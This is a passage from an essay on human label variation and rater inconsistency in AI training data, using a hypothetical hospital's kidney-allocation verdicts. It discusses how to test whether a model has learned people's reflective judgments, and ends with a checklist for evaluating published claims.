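| Full spread | The share of people who give each verdict | Mixes differences between people with occasion noise |
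| Models of individual raters | What a particular person would say | Needs many verdicts from each person |
| Dropping inconsistent raters | What the remaining people would say | May change the target |

Suppose 70% of raters would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. Models usually learn by minimising a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the recorded verdict. If q is the probability the model gives to the younger patient, its average penalty is:

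−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This penalty is smallest when q is 0.7. If the project replaces the verdicts with a majority label, the penalty becomes −ln(q), which is smallest when q is 1. Both models choose the younger patient, but the one trained on the majority label is certain about a question on which three people in ten disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels force false confidence on ambiguous cases.

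The hospital can keep to one verdict per training case and still teach the model this 70%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one verdict at a time, drawn at random from those available, has the same expected objective as training on the full spread. With enough similar cases, single verdicts from randomly assigned raters should also teach the model how people's verdicts split.

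Keeping the spread of verdicts in the training labels improves a model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of keeping the spread from the effect of collecting new labels, which earlier work had mixed together. Collecting new labels changes the most common verdict on some items, which can improve accuracy even if the project then discards the spread. Keeping the spread mainly helped by bringing the models' probabilities closer to how people divided on contested items.

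Majority labels still have some advantages. Dorner and Hardt cite work by Cheng and colleagues which found that using every label worked better when the statistical model fitted the data but could fail when it didn't, while majority voting was more robust. A majority label may be enough for a hospital that needs a single decision, but if the hospital wants to send uncertain cases to a committee, the model has to identify those cases.

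### Models of individual raters

A project can also try to preserve minority views by predicting each rater separately, but such models tend to be worst at predicting raters with unusual views. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), raters judged how one passage of text relates to the next, for example as a cause or a contrast. Models of individual raters did notably worse on those who seldom agreed with the majority, and performed poorly when raters were inconsistent on difficult cases.

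*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found the same link with disagreement across several datasets. The models did not do significantly better on people who had given more answers, though the researchers had expected them to. Extra data may still help, since the datasets weren't designed to vary how much each person answered.

A model may predict a rater who disagrees with the majority poorly because it failed to learn that person's settled view, or because the person answers less consistently. Only giving raters the same cases more than once can separate these explanations. Keswani and colleagues repeated cases and found much higher prediction error for people with unstable choices. A project that finds high error for a minority of raters should therefore compare that error with how well those raters' earlier answers predict their later answers to the same cases before collecting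 more verdicts from them.

### Dropping inconsistent raters or weak preferences

Keeping only strong preferences can remove some inconsistent answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

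The percentages imply 46 strong preferences and 29 weak ones, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Even if the difference is real, a model's score on strong preferences is little evidence of how it handles close cases.

Removing people is riskier than removing answers, partly because the people removed may have changed their verdicts for good reasons. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts, taking about six minutes per text, and later labelled some of the texts again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44 (Krippendorff's alpha), but according to the study, perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in skill. The experts' agreement with each other rose slightly between the two rounds, from 0.383 to 0.405, which might mean that some of the changes were improvements.

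### Inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues make the broadest case that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before training on them. They searched two public datasets for pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer a request. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they counted as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

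Both figures include differences that may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical replies. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs compared requests that the researchers considered unequally harmful, such as a mild and a graphic description of animal cruelty. On the three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, people's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

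They took the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and AI model were the same, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Pairs | Example of one person's scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
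| Measurement artefact: a fault in the task or a careless reading | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | Use for training |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 pairs, but that isn't the rate among ratings in general. The researchers chose these pairs because the scores were inconsistent, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. They also classified the pairs partly by asking whether they could imagine a real preference about the content. This nearly guaranteed that all 18 pairs about generic content, such as greetings, would be classified as non-attitudes, as they were. But someone might have scored the same greeting differently because they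 had just seen better or worse replies.

Two of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms illustrate the difference between random and one-sided error. People rated two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, and two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

| Pair | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
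| Software | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals changed their scores between wordings about equally often on the software question and the reactor request. On the software question the changes cancelled out, so a model trained on many people's scores would learn nearly the same score for both wordings. On the reactor request the changes were mostly in the same direction, so the model would learn that the second wording is less harmful. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some people may have had a reason to see a request to ignore alarms as worse.

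### Why dropping raters changed the harm verdicts

In PluriHarms, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped when researchers removed the less consistent raters. The more consistent half had given harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

This analysis didn't use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

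inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the theme explains nothing about the person's scores. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who notices the differences will get a higher ratio than someone who doesn't.

Suppose two people rate five requests about weapons and five about office work. Both score every office request 0. The first person scores every weapons request 100, while the second scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, depending on how much dangerous detail each one asks for. On weapons, the first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 0.6, so the second looks less consistent, even though both might give exactly the same scores again next month. The second person also has a lower average score across all ten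 requests, 25 against 50.

People who score a whole theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary within it. Dividing by each person's overall spread only partly corrects for this, as the example shows. Strict raters could therefore look more consistent than lenient ones even if everyone repeated their scores perfectly. Removing the "inconsistent" raters would then mostly remove lenient ones.

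Removing either the more consistent or the less consistent half of raters changed some verdicts in a simulation with panels of five, which is another reason for caution. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different majority verdict on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

The analysis still shows that filtering raters can change what a model learns, even when the filter seems neutral. Before dropping any raters, a project should check whether their verdicts differ on average from those of the raters it would keep. If so, the project needs evidence from repeated cases that the verdicts it would drop are unreliable, and not just lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics and other traits predicted almost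 none of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't screen for it when recruiting.

### Objections to the case for checking preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies. One is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They accept that such models exist but argue that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Another reply is that errors average out over many ratings. They do in the scores for the software question, but not in those for the reactor request.

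A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have no attitude towards greetings, or might have stopped reading. Inattention could explain much of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it, because the researchers still found inconsistencies among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items.

They also concede that human ratings could become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models. The problems may also apply less to deliberated judgments, because people presumably spent seconds on most of these ratings. Someone who spends half an hour on a patient's file is much less likely to have no view, though they could still put one together on the spot.

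They respond to the complaint that checks cost too much by arguing that a few repeats are enough to catch the worst problems. Their lightest scheme repeats 5% to 8% of each person's items. On a task with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would take each person eight to ten hours if a verdict takes half an hour. A project collecting slow verdicts may have to use fewer repeats per person and estimate consistency for the group.

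### A project without a measured noise floor

A model's errors are hard to interpret when nobody has measured how much people's own verdicts vary, as the 2018 project by Oxford researchers and Ought shows. For the political claims, Evans and colleagues scored models by the average squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments. Their best model had an error of 0.123, only 10% lower than the 0.137 from always answering 50%.

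That model pooled other people's judgments of the same claim and ignored who was answering. Models that tried to learn about individual users did no better. One reason was that Evans and colleagues couldn't distinguish real differences between users from noise. On a companion set of estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, they ranked users on half the data and checked the ranking on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of users were all equally accurate. Half the users had answered five questions or fewer, which is too few to learn much about a person's habits.

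They recommended collecting much more data per user and reducing noise with practice questions and clearer wording. They did not mention repeating any question on another day. More questions per user would help reveal differences between people, but without repeats nobody could say how much of the remaining error was unavoidable.

The lowest possible squared error for a model that knows only the person and the claim is the variance of that person's slow judgment between sessions. If people's probabilities typically varied by 35 percentage points, this minimum would be 0.35², or about 0.123, and the best model would already have reached it. If they varied by 10 points, the minimum would be 0.01, and nearly all the error would come from the model. Ought has published the data, but with so few answers per person and 1,769 political claims, the same person would too rarely have judged the same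 claim twice by chance for the data to show which is true. Asking the same people about a hundred of the claims again a month or two later would have given a reasonable estimate of the minimum.

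## Testing the claim that a model has learned what reflection would conclude

The claim that a model has learned what people would conclude on reflection could mean any of four things, and each needs different data to test. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| What the model is supposed to predict | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| A person's next slow verdict | Her slow verdicts on new cases, from a later session than the training data |
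| Her modal verdict | Several slow verdicts from her on each test case, in separate sessions |
| Verdicts reached in other formats | Verdicts on the same cases from formats absent from training, with at least two independent groups in each |
| Where her reflection would end | Verdicts at several stages of much longer reflection, from people who met the arguments in different orders |

If a model is given only the file, a score near the ceiling for single verdicts suggests that it usually predicts a committee member's modal verdict (the one she would reach most often). If the model is also given her fast verdict from the same sitting, it may score that high because the fast verdict reflects her mood that day. Checking her modal verdict requires having her judge the same file in several sessions. The majority verdict from five sessions matches her modal verdict 94% of the time if she has a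 0.8 probability of reaching it in each session, but only 68% of the time if that probability is 0.6.

To test whether a model's learning carries over to other formats, the hospital could train it on verdicts people reached privately and score it against those of discussion groups. Even panels that follow the same procedure often disagree, so a fair test compares the model's score with how often one discussion group matches another. If the model matches the groups much less often than they match each other, it has probably learned something specific to private reflection.

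Nobody has a record of what people would conclude at the end of reflection. Alice, the imaginary reader of Romney's claim, might have seemed close to a stable judgment after nine minutes, but after days of research her judgment was 0%. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether verdicts change less and less as people continue reflecting, and whether people who began along different lines move toward the same verdict.

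A model could correctly predict what people would conclude after full reflection and still score badly at predicting their next judgment. Evans and colleagues scored a hypothetical predictor that gave the fact-checkers' verdict on every political claim with complete confidence. Its average squared error against people's slow judgments was 0.242, worse than the 0.137 from always answering 50%, because people who had at most eight minutes tended to hedge. A second hypothetical predictor used the same verdicts but answered with people's typical judgment of true claims or of false claims. Its error was 0.112, lower than that of any real model in the study. A developer therefore has to decide whether a model should predict the right answer or the judgment people reach in the time allowed.

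### Why overall accuracy says little

Most cases don't separate a model of reflection from a model of first impressions, because fast and slow verdicts usually agree. Suppose the modal slow verdict has a probability of 0.92 on every case, which makes the ceiling 92%. A model that has learned nothing about reflection predicts the modal fast verdict every time. If reflection changes the modal verdict on a share c of cases, this model's expected score is:

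score = (1 − c) × 0.92 + c × 0.08

| Cases where reflection changes the modal verdict | Score of the fast-verdict model | Distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 8.4 points |
| 3% | 89.5% | 2.5 points |

On a test set of 200 cases, this model and one that always predicted the modal slow verdict would give different predictions on about six, and only those six can reveal anything about reflection. A developer could still report the 89.5% as nearly perfect performance, and in a sense it is.

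Something like this may have happened in the 2018 project. Evans and colleagues removed the slow judgments from 97% of the question-and-user pairs in the training data. For the political claims, their best model's error rose only from 0.123 to 0.127, so it kept about 70% of its small advantage over always answering 50%. On the estimation questions, it kept 60% of its advantage. The model had learned mostly from judgments made in the first seconds or minutes. The researchers said the fast and slow judgments were too similar, and recommended tasks that need more thought and research.

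The baselines they list don't include repeating a person's fast judgment, which a model should at least beat before anyone claims it has learned what reflection would conclude. A slightly harder and better baseline would push moderately confident fast judgments a little further in the same direction. In their data, many people started near 50% and became more confident with time, while confident first answers seldom changed, so this rule could beat plain copying without any grasp of the reasons people find when they think.

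### Finding the cases that reflection changes

Looking for people whose slow verdict differs from their fast one will mostly turn up cases where reflection did not change the modal verdict. Suppose the modal fast verdict, like the modal slow one, has a probability of 0.92, and reflection changes the modal verdict on 3% of cases. A single fast verdict and a single slow verdict will then differ on 16.8% of cases, but reflection changed the modal verdict in only 15% of those. In the rest, one of the two verdicts was a lapse.

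Repeated judgments fix this. The table shows the results if researchers collect one, three or five verdicts per case at each speed, flag the cases where the majorities differ, and score models on one new slow verdict per flagged case.

| Verdicts at each speed | Flagged cases that reflection really changed | Fast-verdict model's score on flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 79% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% |
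| 5 | 77% | 27% |

A model that always predicted the most common slow verdict would score 92% in all three rows. Even on cases picked to expose the difference, the fast-verdict model is only 13 points behind it with single verdicts, but 65 points behind with five.

Researchers need to score models on the fresh verdict. If they reuse the single slow verdicts they used to flag the cases, even a model that correctly predicted every modal slow verdict would score only 57%, because so many of the flagged verdicts are lapses.

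For 1,000 cases, five slow verdicts on each would take 2,500 hours at half an hour per verdict, but the hospital can reduce this to a little over 900 hours by working in two stages. It would first collect one fast and one slow verdict on each case, and about 168 pairs would differ. It would then collect five new fast and five new slow verdicts on each of those 168 cases, keep the cases where the new majorities differ, and collect one more slow verdict on each kept case for scoring. On these assumptions, it would find about 25 of the 30 cases that reflection changed, with one or two false alarms. Few people would study the same file that many times, so the hospital would have to draw on a pool of raters and settle for the pool's most common verdict.

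A test could also include cases written so that first impressions are likely to mislead. Gebreegziabher and colleagues summarise research suggesting that immediate judgments rely on cues such as fluency and coherence, while reflective ones can consider later consequences and what a choice rules out. A kidney file might open with a moving letter from one patient's family and give the chance of organ rejection on page nine. Such cases are an easy way to collect changed verdicts, but their results should be reported separately because real files may seldom be built that way.

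A model that contradicted every fast verdict would score very well on cases where reflection changed the most common verdict, so researchers also have to test it on unchanged cases of similar difficulty. The most common verdict can also change when hardly anyone changes their mind, for example if the share of people choosing the younger patient falls from 52% to 48% after reflection. Reporting both percentages avoids this problem.

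### How reliably a change can be measured

With ratings on a scale, researchers can subtract each fast score from the slow one and ask whether the model predicts the difference. The difference is usually much less reliable than either score. If the fast and slow scores have equal variances and independent errors, its reliability is:

((r_fast + r_slow) ÷ 2 − r_between) ÷ (1 − r_between)

Here r_fast is the correlation between two sessions of fast scores, r_slow is the same correlation for slow scores, and r_between is the correlation between fast and slow scores. If r_fast and r_slow are both 0.7 and r_between is 0.6, the reliability of the change is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25.

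If each score has a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.7 means that 0.3 of that variance is noise. The difference between the scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6, or 0.8. The noise from the two scores adds up to 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for real change, so the reliability of the difference is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. According to *The reliability paradox*, the problem arises mainly because subtraction removes most of what two similar measures share but leaves the noise.

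These figures make the difference between the two kinds of model plain.

| Score to predict | Highest possible correlation | Model that knows only stable fast views |
|---|---|---|
| Slow score | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Change from fast to slow | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The fast-view model appears to predict slow scores reasonably well, but it is nearly useless for predicting change. Even its 0.13 correlation with change comes only from predicting that extreme scores will become more moderate. A correlation of 0.4 with change would be most of the achievable maximum, even though it sounds weak.

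*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives an equivalent formula and reports a counter-argument that such differences need not be unreliable. If both scores are reliable and reflection moves some cases much more than others, the difference can be measured well. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5 between fast and slow scores, the formula gives a reliability of 0.8 for the difference. Averaging over several sessions also improves reliability. In the example above, four fast and four slow sessions would raise the reliability of the change from 0.25 to 0.57, and twelve of each would raise it to 0.8.

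The reliability of a difference can be low even when reflection has an effect. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that this reliability means little when everyone changes by the same amount. If reflection lowered every score by exactly ten points, the real change would not vary, so the formula would give zero. Researchers therefore have to report the average shift alongside the reliability.

The formula also fails when both scores come from the same sitting, as they often do. In *Reasoning about climate change*, for example, participants rated their agreement with an argument as quickly as they could, then saw it again and gave a final answer with no time limit. A mood or a misreading can affect both answers. Suppose the two answers share half of the noise in the earlier example. The correlation between fast and slow scores rises to 0.75, and the formula gives −0.2, but a reliability can't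 be negative. The true reliability would be 0.4. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting both scores in each of two separate sittings and correlating the change in one sitting with the change in the other.

### A control for ordinary inconsistency

Some fast and slow verdicts would differ even if reflection did nothing, because two slow verdicts on the same case sometimes differ too. The natural control is to compare the two rates of disagreement. In the example with a ceiling of 92%, two slow verdicts differ on 14.7% of cases. Fast and slow verdicts differ on 16.8% if reflection changes 3% of modal verdicts, and on 21.8% if it changes 10%. If a study reported only that people "changed their minds on reflection in 17% of cases", most of those changes would be noise.

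This comparison can mislead if fast verdicts are noisier than slow ones. Suppose people give the most common verdict with probability 0.8 when they answer quickly and 0.92 when they answer slowly, and reflection never changes which verdict is most common. Fast and slow verdicts will then differ on 24.8% of cases, while two slow verdicts will differ on only 14.7%, even though reflection has only made people more consistent. Researchers can detect this by also measuring how often two fast verdicts differ (32% here), because the average of the fast–fast and slow–slow rates is 23.4%, close to the fast–slow rate.

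The hospital could hold four sessions a month apart, two fast and then two slow. Comparing each session with the next would give all three rates over the same interval. The fast sessions have to come first because someone who has already spent half an hour on a file may remember her conclusion when asked for a quick answer. A second group that gave fast verdicts in all four sessions would show whether opinions were changing even without slow deliberation.

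### Three views of an unstable verdict

Even a well-controlled test doesn't show what the model has learned about. If a committee member chooses the younger patient in March and the older one in April, she may have a settled view that she failed to express one of those times, she may have formed a new view each time, or she may have started reasoning toward a different conclusion each time.

The first possibility fits the political philosopher John Rawls's view in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that a person's sense of justice is like a speaker's sense of grammar, a complicated ability she can use without being able to state its rules. Rawls calls judgments "considered" when this ability is most likely to appear in them "without distortion". He would set aside verdicts given with hesitation, in fear or anger, or by someone who stands to gain. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, many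 psychologists similarly think that stable moral values anchor people's judgments across situations. If they are right, people should at least judge exactly the same case the same way twice, apart from slips. Differences between sessions are then only noise, and averaging enough sessions removes them.

On the second view, people form a verdict only as they answer, so there is no stored verdict for the slips to obscure. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people build preferences when asked, and on the political scientist John Zaller, who held that people have a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones are prominent at the time. A committee member may care about waiting times, years of life and children without giving them fixed weights. People sometimes choose one option over another yet rate the rejected option higher, which is hard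 to explain if they are consulting a single ranking.

People who hold this view can still see value in answers that vary across settings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking the younger patient in 75% of settings can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, unless the variation depends on something irrelevant, such as wording.

The third view starts from how people revise their opinions. In reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her principles and her judgments of particular cases until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. But a person can deal with a conflict between a principle and a judgment in more than one way. Suppose a committee member believes a kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life, and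 then meets a patient who has waited a decade and would gain slightly fewer. She could overrule her sympathy, come back to the case later, change the principle, or decide that the principle wasn't really meant for this kind of case.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated people who make such choices alone. The model ensured that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium, but they seldom converged on the same few equilibria. Some divergence remained even with extensive common ground, such as shared starting principles, shared intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts. The researchers conclude that when real communities agree, interaction between people has probably helped. The simulation shows that careful reflection from the same starting point need not lead to one answer, though it can't show how often real people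 diverge.

Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether the starting judgments or the course of reflection affect it. He said the answers were out of reach. He also distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the first, a person smooths out irregularities in her existing judgments, which is close to finding the verdict she gives most often. In the second, she considers every plausible theory and all the relevant arguments, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the second version, but doubted that anyone could reach it.

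The same difficulty faces philosophers who say that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, perhaps after learning every relevant fact. Facts don't determine how much a long wait should count against extra years of life. Her conclusion might also depend on the order in which she learned the facts and the rules by which she reconciled her conflicting feelings. No one can choose the best procedure by checking which one gives the right answer, because the theory defines the right answer as the one the procedure produces.

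One reply is that reasonable procedures may converge, or at least agree on many cases. Perhaps none of them would give the kidney to a patient whose body is certain to reject it. A developer could then make the more modest claim that the model predicts which verdicts most of them would support. A more sceptical response is that a person settles some of her values by deciding, rather than by discovering them. On that view, even a perfect forecast of her conclusions is only advice, which she is free to reject.

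### What each view predicts

| | Settled view obscured by noise | View constructed in the asking | Several end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, another session | Scattered reversals around one verdict | Stable if the setting stays the same | Changes tend to last |
| New wording or order | No consistent shift | Modal verdict can shift | Early differences can persist |
| Another format | Same modal verdict | Modal verdict follows what the format makes prominent | Verdict depends on which arguments come up and when |
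| Much longer reflection | People gather around their earlier modal verdict | Uncertain, and the setting still matters | Each person settles, but not all in the same place |

Some of the existing evidence fits each column. Order affected philosophers' verdicts and wording affected the results for the reactor requests, and both effects are hard to explain as pure noise around a settled view. Few changes of verdict seem to come from reasons, which counts against lasting changes of path as the explanation for most short-term reversals. However, the studies that found this gave people no new arguments.

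People may also differ in why their answers vary. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 55 participants were in the less stable half for their answers to repeated pairs but in the more stable half for the models fitted to their separate sessions. They seem to have steady priorities but give noisy answers. The larger group that was unstable on both measures may have weighed the facts afresh each time, but careless answers would also make the fitted models disagree. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants may not yet have formed a view, in which case a developer should keep asking and train on later answers. Others may have a view but judge each case individually.

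### Where the data cannot decide

Repeated verdicts alone can't show whether someone is reporting a settled view with some noise or constructing a view each time. If a committee member chooses the younger patient in three sessions out of four, she may have a settled view and depart from it by mistake a quarter of the time, or she may answer from whichever consideration comes to mind, with three quarters of her considerations favouring the younger patient. Both would produce the same data. Rewording the question helps only if it makes a different consideration prominent. A constructed view can also look stable when the hospital always presents files in the same order, so high test-retest agreement in one format doesn't establish that the view existed beforehand.

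Path dependence is even harder to observe, because nobody can deliberate twice from the same starting point. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear either the argument for extra years or the argument for long waits first, then present the other, and ask for verdicts a month later. With 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups on one case would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A clear difference would show that the order affects some people's verdicts, but it wouldn't identify those people. Even if the groups matched, a third argument might later make their verdicts differ.

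Both views can also be true. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody can make their moral judgments coherent while giving incompatible verdicts on the same act. A person who starts reflecting has to keep one verdict and drop the other. If her mood determines which verdict she starts from, and the starting point affects where she ends, she could form a lasting conviction because of a momentary lapse.

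Whether a person's verdicts vary because of noise around a settled view or because her reflection could end in several places matters a great deal for a claim about where reflection would end, though a model can predict next week's verdict without resolving it. If noise obscures a settled view, her most common verdict is a reasonable estimate of where she would end up. If there are several possible end points, a model that confidently predicts one of them is wrong about her, even if she might reach that one.

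### A checklist for published claims

1. **Target.** Decide whether the evidence concerns the next slow verdict, the modal verdict, verdicts in other formats or the end of reflection. Evidence for one is not enough for those further along the list.
2. **Deliberation.** Look for the time people actually spent, whether they did research, and the format. A "considered" verdict may have taken 20 seconds.
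3. **Ceiling.** Check that the same people, or independent groups for group verdicts, repeated a random sample of the test cases in a separate session. Without this, 85% could be excellent or poor.
4. **Fast baseline.** Find the score for repeating fast verdicts, and for a simple rule that adjusts them. If neither appears, overall accuracy is no evidence about reflection.
5. **Changed cases.** Find the model's score where reflection changed the modal verdict, and count the cases. Researchers should have identified them from repeated judgments and scored them on fresh ones, with unchanged cases for comparison.
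6. **Control.** Compare fast–slow disagreement with both slow–slow and fast–fast disagreement over similar intervals. For ratings, look for the average shift and the reliability of the change.
7. **Inputs.** Check whether the model saw anything the person said in the sitting it was predicting. If so, look for its score against a verdict from another day.
8. **Exclusions.** See how many hesitant answers, contested cases and inconsistent people the researchers dropped, and whether the result holds with them included.
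9. **End of reflection.** Look for much longer deliberation, strong arguments on each side and randomly varied order. If people who took different routes stayed apart, the model should predict the range of conclusions and not just one.
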